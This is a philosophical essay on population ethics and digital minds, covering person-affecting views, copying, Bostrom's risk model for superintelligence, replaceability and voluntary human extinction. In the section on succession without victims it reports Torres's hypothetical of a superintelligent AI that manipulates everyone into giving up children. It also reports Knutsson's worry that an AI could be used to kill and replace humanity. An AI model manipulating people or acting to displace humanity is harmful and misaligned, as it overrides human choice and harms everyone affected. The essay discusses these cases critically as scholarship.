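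Frick's own account has neither problem. On his account, a developer who cannot give a mind a life worth living has a strong reason not to create it, and happiness in other minds is not the same kind of reason in favor of creation. This matters because the first digital lives may not be good, as Caviola and Saad's survey suggests.

A strict asymmetry might seem to rule out having human children too, since any child could turn out to have a miserable life. Frick replies that we should discount a possible child's complaint by the tiny chance that this child will exist and be miserable, and then weigh it against the certain and heavy burden that a ban on having children would place on would-be parents. This defence doesn't carry over easily to digital minds. Nobody knows that their chance of misery is tiny, and a company forbidden to build a conscious product doesn't bear a burden like that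 of a person forbidden to have children. The cases would be more alike if existing people badly needed something that required conscious digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on asymmetric views, existing humans should make large sacrifices to avoid creating digital minds with enormously negative welfare. But they also describe a version that would restore a reason to create happy ones. This version does not require people to fill the future with happiness, only to make sure that it does not contain more bad than good. If later generations were likely to create many suffering minds, it could become very important to create super-beneficiaries whose happiness would offset the suffering. Anyone who uses the asymmetry to argue against replacing humanity therefore has to deny that happiness in one mind can offset misery in another in this way.

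### No reason to create future humans either

On a narrow view, the happiness of a possible being is no reason to create it, whether it would be a human child or a digital mind. The view removes one argument for replacing humanity, but it does not imply that people should have human descendants rather than digital ones, or any descendants at all.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people could live for a thousand years by a method that left them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. If only the welfare of existing people counts, they have done nothing wrong. In a starker case that Thornley mentions, everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless one person puts up with the small pain of scratching their finger.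 Scratching the finger would be wrong on a hard view, and permissible but not required on a soft view.

The most common argument against letting humanity die out is that a long future would contain a vast number of happy lives. *It's Good To Create Happy People*, a recent critique of person-affecting views, suggests that there could be 10⁵² future people or more. In an earlier essay, *Adding Happy People*, Pummer rejected the asymmetry and argued that we have a strong reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives. But this argument assumes that creating happy beings makes the world better, so it favours digital minds if they would be happier or more numerous.

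Person-affecting views still count the interests of people alive now. Frick discusses Samuel Scheffler's idea that much of what people do, from cancer research to keeping up traditions, has a point only if they believe others will come after them. On a person-affecting view, this gives living people a claim against an early end to humanity. But Frick expects this concern to fade within a few generations. Digital heirs might also satisfy part of it by carrying on a tradition or a science, though they would have little use for a cure for cancer.

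The philosopher James Lenman accepts that it makes no difference in itself when humanity goes extinct. He argues that few people think the world would be much better with more humans at any one time, so it is unclear why it should be better to have more of them over a longer time. Frick agrees that additional happy lives are not the reason to keep humanity going, but he finds Lenman's conclusion too hard to believe. He appeals instead to humanity's final value, which is the value it has for its own sake, apart from the welfare of the additional people who would live.

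## Do person-affecting views still protect humans once digital minds exist?

Narveson's slogan implies that people have no reason to create happy digital minds but do have reason to make existing minds happier. Once a digital mind exists, its welfare counts on all the main person-affecting views. Presentists count it because the mind exists now, necessitarians because the mind will have existed whatever people choose next, and actualists because the mind is actual. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications from person-affecting principles disappear for minds that already exist.

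Suppose a human with welfare 10 and a digital mind with welfare 100 both exist, and the human's resources could raise the digital mind's welfare to 1,000. The human would lose at most 10 and the digital mind would gain 900. Thornley observes that person-affecting views typically add up the welfare of the people who count, and any view that does so favours the transfer as strongly as the total view. Even Bader's ranking, which does not compare populations of different sizes, favours it, because the same two individuals exist in both outcomes. A defender of the human could still appeal to property rights or to special ties between humans, but neither is part of a person-affecting view.

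### Sharing an income with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom use universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to illustrate the problem. Many people propose it as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a state can pay a million people just enough to live on, and 99 million digital minds then acquire an equal right to the payment. Each share would fall to 1% of what a human needs. If a digital mind needs only a 120th of a human's energy, as in the earlier example, the payment would be enough for every digital mind but too little for any human.

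Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be no better for humans, since the sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind another year. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to avoid this. The state could favour humans over minds with equal status and greater need, or it could limit how fast digital minds reproduce. They defend such limits by arguing that human societies would surely restrict reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. A person-affecting view makes the limits easier to justify, because a mind that nobody creates is not worse off.

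Limits on reproduction do not weaken the claims of digital minds that already exist, and those claims could be very strong. Companies might routinely delete obsolete digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind facing deletion could be psychologically mature and capable of a long life, yet have existed only briefly. If dying young is a great misfortune for someone who could have lived long, these minds have a powerful claim to resources that would extend their lives.

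The limits also don't stop an existing mind from gaining by running faster. At the same ratio, the resources that sustain one human for a year could give a single sped-up mind about 120 years of experience. No human can gain extra life from resources at anything like that rate, and the mind's gain has to count on a person-affecting view.

### Refusing to create the claimants

If digital minds would have such strong claims, humans might do better never to create them. The argument runs as follows:

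1. Once super-beneficiaries exist, people will be obliged to give them most of the world's scarce resources.
2. Giving up those resources will make existing humans worse off.
3. The happiness of super-beneficiaries is not a reason to create them.
4. So existing people have a reason not to create them, and the happiness of the new minds does not count against it.

Nicholas Agar's argument against creating posthumans has a similar structure. On a hard view, no amount of digital happiness can override this reason, whereas a soft view only permits people to refuse.

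The second step is open to doubt because digital workers could make the economy many orders of magnitude larger, and humans with a tiny share of it might be richer than they are now. A person-affecting view would then favour creating digital minds for the sake of the humans.

The step also assumes that the people who lose are alive when the choice is made. If digital minds impoverish humans only a century later, the non-identity problem applies, and on a narrow person-affecting view they make nobody worse off. The argument for refusing to create the digital minds then fails, although there is still no duty to create them.

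How much the argument protects humans therefore depends on how quickly the digital population grows. If it grew as fast as the median expert forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey, the argument would apply to most of the humans who stood to lose, because they would already be alive. If growth took two centuries, the argument would apply to almost nobody. A wide person-affecting view could let future humans' complaints count again, but it also favours better-off digital minds over humans.

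Shulman and Bostrom prefer to settle everyone's share in advance. They compare three policies: humans get all resources, super-beneficiaries get all of them, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because the digital economy would be so large.

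The bargain would be hard to keep. Once the digital minds exist, giving them the last 0.01% as well would do more good than leaving it to humans, so a person-affecting view that adds up welfare would favour taking it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. Both acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent, since many people would object to doing the same to human children through genetic engineering.

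### How a third option changes the verdict

Person-affecting views also protect humans less reliably when people can choose to share the world with digital minds. The problem is a version of a puzzle about Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the puzzle with numbers from the philosopher Michael Huemer. World A contains a million people at welfare 100. In World A+, the same people are at 101, and another 99 million people are at 1. In World Z, all 100 million are at 3.

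A+ seems better than A, since the original people gain and the additional people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since the same people have more total welfare, shared equally. Many impersonal views conclude that Z is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. On a person-affecting view, however, Z is worse than A because the welfare of the original million people falls from 100 to 3, so the three judgments form a cycle.

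The essay constructs a similar case with digital minds. The figures in the smaller version below are for lifetime welfare. The humans are alive now, and they die early in the digital world.

| | Humans alone | Shared world | Digital world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 10 each | 12 each | 1 each |
| 1,000 digital minds | do not exist | 1 each | 1,000 each |

If the only choice is between humans alone and the digital world, narrow person-affecting views protect the humans, because each would lose 9 units of welfare. The case is more complicated if the shared world is also an option. The humans are better off there than alone, but the shared world contains exactly the same individuals as the digital world. Moving from the shared world to the digital one would reduce the humans' welfare by 1,100 in total and raise the digital minds' by 999,000.

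Different views break the circle in different places:

| View | Humans alone or digital world? | With the shared world as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and narrow necessitarianism | Humans alone | Shared world |
| Dasgupta's two-step view | Humans alone | Humans alone |
| Thomas's asymmetric view | Either is permissible | Digital world |
| Total view | Digital world | Digital world |

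The philosopher Teruji Thomas's view shows most clearly how adding an option can remove protection for humans. On this view, one outcome beats another if it contains more total welfare and does less harm. Harm is how much less welfare individuals have than they would have had in the other outcome, and nobody is harmed in an outcome where they do not exist. People may choose any outcome that no other available outcome beats. The digital world contains more welfare than the humans-only world but harms the humans, so neither beats the other. Once the shared world is available, it beats the humans-only world, and the digital world beats the shared world. Adding the shared world therefore leaves the digital world as the only permissible choice, even though nobody chooses the shared world.

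Presentists and necessitarians avoid this result by ignoring the digital minds' interests when choosing whether to create them. They choose a world in which 1,000 digital minds have lives barely worth living, although those minds could have had wonderful ones. The choice is also unstable, because once the digital minds exist, their welfare counts, and the same views then favour moving to the digital world if that is still possible.

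The economist Partha Dasgupta's view anticipates the problem by first ruling out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, which eliminates the shared world. It then selects the remaining outcome that is best for the people who will exist in any case, which is the one with only humans. *Repugnance and replacement* tentatively favours a view of this kind. Humans who forgo the shared world hurt only themselves, whereas choosing it would be unfair to the digital minds.

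Dasgupta's view gives the humans the best protection in this example, but a small change would remove it. If the digital world contained 1,001 digital minds instead of 1,000, the populations would no longer be the same size, so the first step would not rule out the shared world and the second would select it. The essay suggests repairing the first step so that it rules out any outcome that several plausible theories all rank below another. A fully wide version of Dasgupta's view has a different weakness, because it recommends the digital world in the essay's larger example.

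That example adds a trillion future humans, which makes the effect of the third option even stranger. Suppose that, on some view, we should minimise harm and identify individuals narrowly. If the only options are humans alone and the digital world, the view favours humans alone, because 8 billion living humans would each lose 990 in the digital world. The shared world would give every human 1,000 more than they have alone. Once the shared world is also an option, choosing humans alone leaves about a trillion people 1,000 short of what they could have had, a total harm of roughly 1,000 trillion. Choosing the digital world causes only about 16 trillion in harm, all of it to living humans, because the future humans never exist. The view now favours replacing humanity over humans alone, just because future humans could have had better lives.

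### When a mind can be copied

Both the refusal argument and the case for limiting reproduction depend on the distinction between creating a new individual and benefiting an existing one. Thornley's fission problem challenges that distinction. In it, surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, share her psychology, and her stream of consciousness continues into both. If the surgeons do nothing, Anna's life has welfare 80. If they operate, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 afterwards.

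A person-affecting view must determine whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives no reason to create them. None of the possible answers is comfortable:

- If both are extra, a hard view requires the surgeons to leave Anna alone. But if only one half of her brain survived, she would seem to gain another 100. It is hard to see how the survival of the other half could turn this gain into a loss.
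- If only one is extra, the choice between them is arbitrary, since the two halves may be alike in every relevant way.
- If each counts as half extra, the view can forbid what is best for Anna. Suppose that she has 10 before the split and that Lefty and Righty have 60 each. Halving their welfare gives a total of 70, less than the 80 she would have without the operation. Yet this is better for her than a split in which Lefty gets 90 and Righty 10, and even that seems better for her than 80, because she would have 100 through Lefty alone.
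- If neither is extra, their welfare counts in full. The view then favours making happy copies of people, sometimes in preference to relieving the suffering of someone else.

The last answer also leads to what Thornley calls Repugnant Fission, where dividing every happy person into enough people with lives barely worth living would count as an improvement. A person-affecting view can therefore either forbid what is best for the only person who already exists, or face the same kinds of problems as the total view. A defender could blame these problems on adding up welfare, but Thornley replies that any better rule for combining welfare would help impersonal views just as much.

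Software is routinely copied, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a digital mind would be a new person or another instance of the old one. On a person-affecting view, the answer could decide whether a human keeps their resources. Suppose a digital mind already exists with a welfare of 1,000, and a human's resources could run nine copies of it, each with another 1,000. If the copies are new people, their happiness gives no reason to run them. If each copy continues the original's life, copying benefits an existing mind by 9,000, while the human would lose at most 10. Increasing the digital population by copying would then count for as much on a person-affecting view as it does on the total view.

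One reply is that the original mind keeps running, so only the copies are new. This works when there is an obvious original. But an operator could save a mind, shut it down, and start ten copies on ten machines at once, none with a better claim to be the original. Treating all ten as new people would suggest that a digital mind dies whenever an operator moves it to another machine by the same method.

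Thornley has some sympathy for a more radical argument. Perhaps there is no fact about which later person is Anna, and people can only stipulate an answer. If so, it is odd for a moral obligation to depend on that stipulation. Institutions could still adopt a rule for practical purposes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. If duplicates also had to share a basic income, people could not multiply their payments by copying themselves, but this would not settle how much the copies' welfare matters.

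### Why existing people might want advanced AI sooner

A person-affecting view can even favour taking a large risk of human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people alive now matter. He sets aside digital minds with moral status. He argues that existing people will die anyway without a medical breakthrough, which superintelligence might provide, and compares launching it to a risky operation for a fatal disease.

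His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The acceptable risk is much lower if AI brings only 20 extra years, but even then it is far from small.

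| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Maximum risk if quality of life is unchanged | Maximum risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% |

These figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better, but people die in the meantime. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months; with 50%, it is 9.4 years. In both cases, the risk at launch is still about 19%. Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, discounts future years by 3% annually, and gives extra years diminishing value. The delays become 1.1 and 8.4 years, and the risks at launch become 17.9% and 20.6%.

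In more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best policy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Better medicine would justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls sharply before the launch. Giving priority to the worse off shortens the best pause, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

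Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless headed a summary of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the conclusion that "we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for reckless recommendations. He thinks that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

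Critics in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* point out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. They also object that living people care about their children and the future of humanity, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom replies there that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole of morality, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations. That spending doesn't show that people would be content for humanity to end. A person-affecting view that counted living people's preferences could treat extinction as a serious loss to them without giving any weight to the happiness of the unborn.

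Another objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the paper's models compare survival only with death. AI might instead leave many people in inescapable servitude, and the acceptable risk would be lower if such outcomes were likely.

The simple model also treats human extinction as no worse than the same expected number of individual deaths. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the fraction of the population that dies, so killing 97 people in every hundred to give the other three 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42. Many people would find that appalling. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, since killing 97 in every hundred would at least leave survivors who could rebuild.

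Leaving out digital minds affects the benefits as well as the risks. Humans would live the promised 1,400 years only if they kept enough resources to do so. If the AI systems that cure ageing turn out to be conscious, their welfare will count too, and the energy that keeps a human alive for centuries might give one of them many thousands of years of life.

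## May living people, or humanity as a whole, be replaced by better-off newcomers?

On the total view, a painless death is bad mainly because the world loses the welfare the victim would have had. Creating someone else with at least as much welfare makes up for that loss. Philosophers call a being replaceable if it is permissible to kill it painlessly as long as one creates another whose life will be at least as good as the rest of the first one's would have been.

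The idea that living beings may be replaced comes from an old defence of eating meat. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since farmers breed pigs only because people eat them. In *Taking Life*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) points out that this reasoning would also justify replacing humans. If it is good to create happy life, people should apparently remove most of humanity to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals, such as mice. The argument for replacing humanity with digital minds has the same structure.

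### Why Singer thought persons irreplaceable

In 1979 Singer argued that some conscious beings are replaceable but that persons, who are aware of themselves as existing over time, are not. He was then a preference utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how well they satisfy preferences. A being with no idea of its own future cannot want to go on living. Killing it painlessly frustrates none of its desires, and another animal can have the pleasures it would have had. A person may want to finish a degree, raise children or simply stay alive, and the birth of someone else does not satisfy those desires. Singer came to accept that the same reasoning makes newborn babies replaceable, and many people vilified him for it.

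On this view, living adults may not be replaced, and neither may any digital mind that wants to go on existing. But a digital mind that felt pleasure and had no sense of its own future could be replaced.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that Singer could draw this distinction. Preference utilitarians aim to satisfy preferences as much as possible, and allow other people's preferences to outweigh one person's desire to live. Hart asked why newly created preferences could not outweigh it too. If they can, a digital mind with a great many satisfied desires could replace a person.

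Singer answered with what he calls the debit view of preferences. He compares creating an unsatisfied desire to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. For example, nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. A newcomer's satisfied desires therefore can't make up for frustrating an existing person's desire to live. The debit view also explains the procreation asymmetry, since a miserable child's unsatisfied desires are debits that can't be cancelled, while a child who gets everything she wants leaves the ledger as it was.

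But no real child gets everything she wants, so even a very happy life leaves a small debit. This implies that it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. Singer considers this a serious objection.

The debit view also does little to protect humanity's future from replacement. Singer uses it to explain why ruining the climate is wrong even if doing so changes who will exist. The people on the ruined planet would have more unsatisfied desires than the people who would otherwise have lived. By the same reasoning, a digital generation would be better than a human one if its designers gave it desires that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, and such a mind would leave no debit.

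Singer has conceded that the view does not fully protect living people either. Replying to readers in the National Humanities Center's comments on *Taking Life* (2011), he explained that the view rules out killing someone to replace them with someone whose life would be equally good. It leaves open whether killing could be justified for the sake of a much better life, which is what advocates of succession promise.

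### McMahan's critique

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, agrees with Singer that persons are not replaceable but rejects his reasons. He begins with thirst, which Bernard Williams called a conditional desire. People want water if they are going to stay alive, but they don't stay alive in order to drink it. Williams used the term "categorical" for desires that give people a reason to go on living, as a wish to write a novel might.

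We are born without categorical desires and develop them as we mature. On a preference-based theory, if satisfying a desire only returned us to a neutral state, no life could be better than neutral, and any life with a lasting frustration would be worse than neutral. McMahan concludes that acquiring a desire and satisfying it must be a positive good. If it is good for someone who already exists, it should also be good for a newcomer, so Hart's challenge stands.

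To avoid implying that nobody should have children, Singer had added a second kind of value. Happiness, love and knowledge, he suggested, are good whether or not anyone already wants them. McMahan replies that this leaves Singer with a dilemma:

- If these goods can outweigh frustrated desires, having children is permissible. But then enough happiness in the lives of newcomers can also outweigh one person's frustrated desire to live.
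- If they can never outweigh frustrated desires, persons are irreplaceable. But then having children is wrong, because every child will have some desires that nobody can satisfy.

Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. McMahan thinks this makes no difference to whether persons are replaceable. The important question is whether a theory counts the good of beings who will exist only if someone creates them. If it does not, even mice are irreplaceable, but the theory has the familiar problem of giving no reason to avoid creating miserable beings.

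McMahan next considers Singer's appeal to the non-identity problem. Singer agrees with Parfit that failing to cure a fetus is no worse than knowingly conceiving a child with the same condition when waiting would have produced a different, healthy child. This suggests that creating a better-off individual can matter as much as benefiting an existing one. McMahan objects that the parents' choice doesn't change how many people ever live, whereas killing one person and creating another increases that number.

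He illustrates the difference with a choice between saving a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, and creating a new person who would live to 60. Either choice provides 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the existing one, and Parfit never claimed that it was.

This objection counts against replacing the 20-year-old but not against replacing the species, because living people could create one digital mind in place of each child they would have had. McMahan accepts that there is a reason to create a better-off individual instead of a worse-off one, so his view, like Frick's Selection Requirement, seems to favour creating the digital generation.

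### Interests, numbers and constraints

McMahan's own account is based on interests. The strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit would be and how closely things like memories, desires and character connect them to their future self. These connections are very weak in a newborn and normally strong in an adult. McMahan also thinks there is a reason to create happy individuals, but that it is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it.

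Giving existing interests priority would prevent most one-for-one replacements, but enough newcomers could still outweigh one person. Suppose the reason not to take a unit of welfare from an existing human is 500 times as strong as the reason to create a unit in a new being. In the standard example, the human's 10 units would then count for 5,000. Five new digital minds with 1,000 units each would match that, and six would outweigh it.

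McMahan therefore adds deontological constraints, which forbid harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it, even when doing so would do more good. He doesn't think these constraints are absolute. Replacing a person could be permissible in extreme conditions, but he is satisfied if such conditions never arise in practice.

Digital minds make extreme conditions easier to imagine. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, more than 10⁴⁸ for every human alive. If some finite number of happy newcomers can override the constraint against killing, 10⁵⁸ might well be enough.

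There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to deny that killing humans would be necessary. Shulman and Bostrom's proposed bargain leaves humans 0.01% of all resources, so killing them would free only a tiny share for digital minds. The other is to limit what can override the constraint. Perhaps it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a vast number of deaths, but never merely to create happy beings. This second reply protects living people no matter how many digital minds could exist or how happy they would be.

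McMahan's priority for existing interests no longer favours humans once digital minds exist, because their interests are then existing interests too. He also holds that constraints protect an individual more strongly the higher its moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities, so he can accept the replacement of some animals. If digital minds had much greater capacities than humans, the constraint against harming them might be stronger than the constraint against harming us. A defender of humanity could avoid this by holding that everyone above a certain level of capacity has the same status, but McMahan's graded account doesn't provide such a level.

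### Would utilitarians have to approve of killing everyone?

Utilitarians accept no constraints of this kind, so they need another way to address mass killing. Negative utilitarianism holds that our only duty is to minimise suffering. Critics have argued since the 1950s that it would require anyone who could kill everyone painlessly to do so, because the dead don't suffer. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that ordinary utilitarianism has implications at least as objectionable.

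In a case Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total welfare will be slightly greater. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right. It implies the same in Suboptimal Paradise, where the victims live in a world without any suffering. Knutsson expects prioritarianism to have similar implications. Dale Jamieson described a similar replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers have barely discussed it since.

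Utilitarians could reply that the killing would be less terrible than it sounds because the replacements' lives would be so good. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian, describes a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and thinks that humans should step down for such successors. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful succession in mind. Knutsson also thinks that people find killing least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker. Making room for additional happiness does not seem a good enough reason for such a serious act.

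Another reply is that killing everyone would never turn out best in practice, because other people would resist, cooperation usually works better, and an AI designed to fill the universe with happiness might fill it with suffering. Knutsson finds it plausible that ordinary utilitarianism will favour a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI. But he argues that someone might one day be confident enough in an AI's values to use it to kill and replace everyone. AI is also one of the more feasible means of causing human extinction, and, unlike a pathogen, it could create the replacements.

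This practical reply is a good reason for caution today, but it is weaker against the argument for succession, which assumes the digital minds will be as happy as promised. Under that assumption, a utilitarian would have no reason to leave humans their 0.01% once taking it was safe.

Utilitarians can also advise people to develop a firm disposition never to kill, because this may produce better results than calculating the effects of each act. Knutsson objects that this advice does not make it wrong to kill and replace people. The advice also need not apply to everyone, since the best disposition for a dictator or the head of a powerful company might allow killing when vast amounts of welfare are at stake.

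Knutsson denies that any experience is better than neutral. If he is right, digital bliss gives no reason to replace anyone, but human happiness also gives no reason to keep humanity going.

### A succession without victims

Constraints against killing and coercion rule out a violent takeover and forced sterilisation, but not Shiller's voluntary replacement, in which people choose digital successors over human children.

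Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Only the last two count for a contractualist, so extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on existing people.

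That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, after which humanity dies out over about 120 years. People who care only about how extinction happens would presumably not object if the AI used good arguments and no coercion. But Torres's AI is superhumanly good at manipulating people. Someone who gives up having children because an AI exploited their psychological weaknesses has not chosen freely, and many deontologists would condemn manipulation as they condemn force.

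Economic pressure is a more ordinary threat. If digital minds owned almost everything and land and food became very expensive, humans might stop having children because they could not afford them. Nobody would have killed or forced anyone. A constraint against harm would apply if the digital minds had taken the resources from humans, but it's less clear that it would if they had only outbid humans for them.

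The last generation might also suffer. David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, accepts that creating some new people might be justified if the last humans would otherwise be miserable. Shiller expects the last humans' digital descendants to keep them company. If he is right, and everyone has chosen freely, no one alive has grounds for complaint.

### Is the end of humanity bad in itself?

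Any remaining objection to replacing humanity depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process involves suffering or early death. On further-loss views, it's also bad that humanity no longer exists.

Narveson holds an equivalence view, and Torres holds one with some qualifications. People with such views can regard a violent extinction as the worst possible catastrophe, because it would kill everyone, but they do not object to a voluntary one. Stoner, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, likewise argues that someone can prefer humanity to end sooner without being incoherent or hating people.

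The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in the nineteenth century. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit similarly argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone would destroy humanity's whole future.

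Most further-loss views concern losses that digital successors could prevent, so these views are a weaker defence against succession than they may seem. The table lists the main losses that Torres discusses.

| What extinction would end | Could digital successors continue it? |
|---|---|
| Future welfare | Yes, and they might greatly increase it |
| The existence of beings who can act for moral reasons | Yes, if they can act for such reasons |
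| Unfinished projects, such as a complete science | Often, though they could not achieve peace among humans |
| Singing, jokes, friendships and family celebrations | Only in digital forms |
| Memories of the dead | Yes, if they cared to preserve them |

On Sidgwick's view, extinction is bad only because of the future welfare it would prevent. Any view of this kind favours happier successors. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) defends such a view against philosophers who also value humanity's existence in itself.

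Others doubt that welfare explains the loss. In the abstract of a paper announced by Queen's University, Owen Clifton argues that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though the dystopia could contain more total happiness. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that an early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important tasks undone. This explanation doesn't depend on the amount of welfare in the future, so happier digital minds would not automatically be an improvement, though they might finish the tasks.

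On some definitions, humanity could survive the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Two people who agree that human extinction would be terrible may therefore disagree completely about humans being replaced by digital minds. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the concept, argues that what people mean by the word depends on what they value about humans. Calling digital minds human does not show that they would have those valued qualities.

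In *On Becoming Extinct*, Lenman (2002) sees no impersonal reason to care when humanity ends, but he still doesn't think living people should be indifferent to it. As Handfield explains in *A Good Exit*, Lenman compares the prospect of being the last generation to discovering that one cannot have children. Like Scheffler, he thinks many human projects depend on successors. Since humanity cannot last forever, some generation will suffer the disappointment of being the last whenever the end comes.

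Handfield adds that people who would be the last generation always have something to gain from postponing extinction. The later generation that becomes the last instead does not lose by the delay, because without it that generation would not have existed. These reasons therefore consistently favour keeping humanity going, at least while its members have lives worth living.

Objections to extinction based on living people's disappointment and interrupted projects are weaker when extinction is voluntary. A couple who decide against having children do not suffer the disappointment of a couple who cannot have them, and people who prefer digital heirs may not feel that their projects have been cut short. Those who still want human descendants have a complaint only if others prevent them from having any.

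In practice, the constraints that protect living people could be enough to save the species. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to avoid dying out for lack of genetic diversity. A community above the necessary size could keep humanity in existence by continuing to have children, and the constraints would forbid anyone to stop it by force. If no community that large wanted to continue, the constraints would not require anyone to do so. An objection to that choice would have to appeal to something of value in humanity that digital successors could not replace, or to a special reason for humans to care about their own kind.

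## Do critical-level views favour humans over minds with more intense lives?

Person-affecting views deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Critical-level views accept that it can, but only if the new lives are good enough. The economists Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, gave these views their mathematical form, and later developed them with Walter Bossert. In the simplest version, critical-level utilitarianism, each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed amount, the critical level *c*:

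value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If *c* is zero, this is the total view. If *c* is 5, a life at welfare 10 adds 5 to the value of the world, a life at 5 adds nothing, and a life at 3 subtracts 2. The person at 3 has a life worth living and may be glad to be alive, but on this view their existence makes the world worse.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The reason to accept such an odd result is to avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any number of wonderful ones. Parfit imagines a life barely worth living as containing little besides Muzak and potatoes. If such a life has welfare 0.01 and the critical level is 5, each one subtracts 4.99 from the total, so no number of them can outweigh a very happy population.

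The same problem arises between species. O'Brien points out in *Totalism, animals and the repugnant conclusion* that, on the total view, a vast population of animals with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of happy humans. Species also differ in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare, so the most efficient species might have the best claim to the planet.

A thousand digital minds at welfare 3 have a total of 3,000, so on the total view they outweigh one human at 10. With a critical level of 5, each digital mind counts as a loss of 2, or 2,000 in all, while the human counts as a gain of 5. A critical level therefore answers one version of the argument for succession, in which enormous numbers of minds with low welfare outweigh humanity. But the same 3,000 units of welfare could go to fewer, better-off minds.

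| Who lives | Total view | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One human at 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 digital minds at 3 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| 500 digital minds at 6 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Three digital minds at 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,985 |

The three digital populations are equally good on the total view. The critical-level view ranks the population with the three most intense lives much higher, because it subtracts the critical level only three times.

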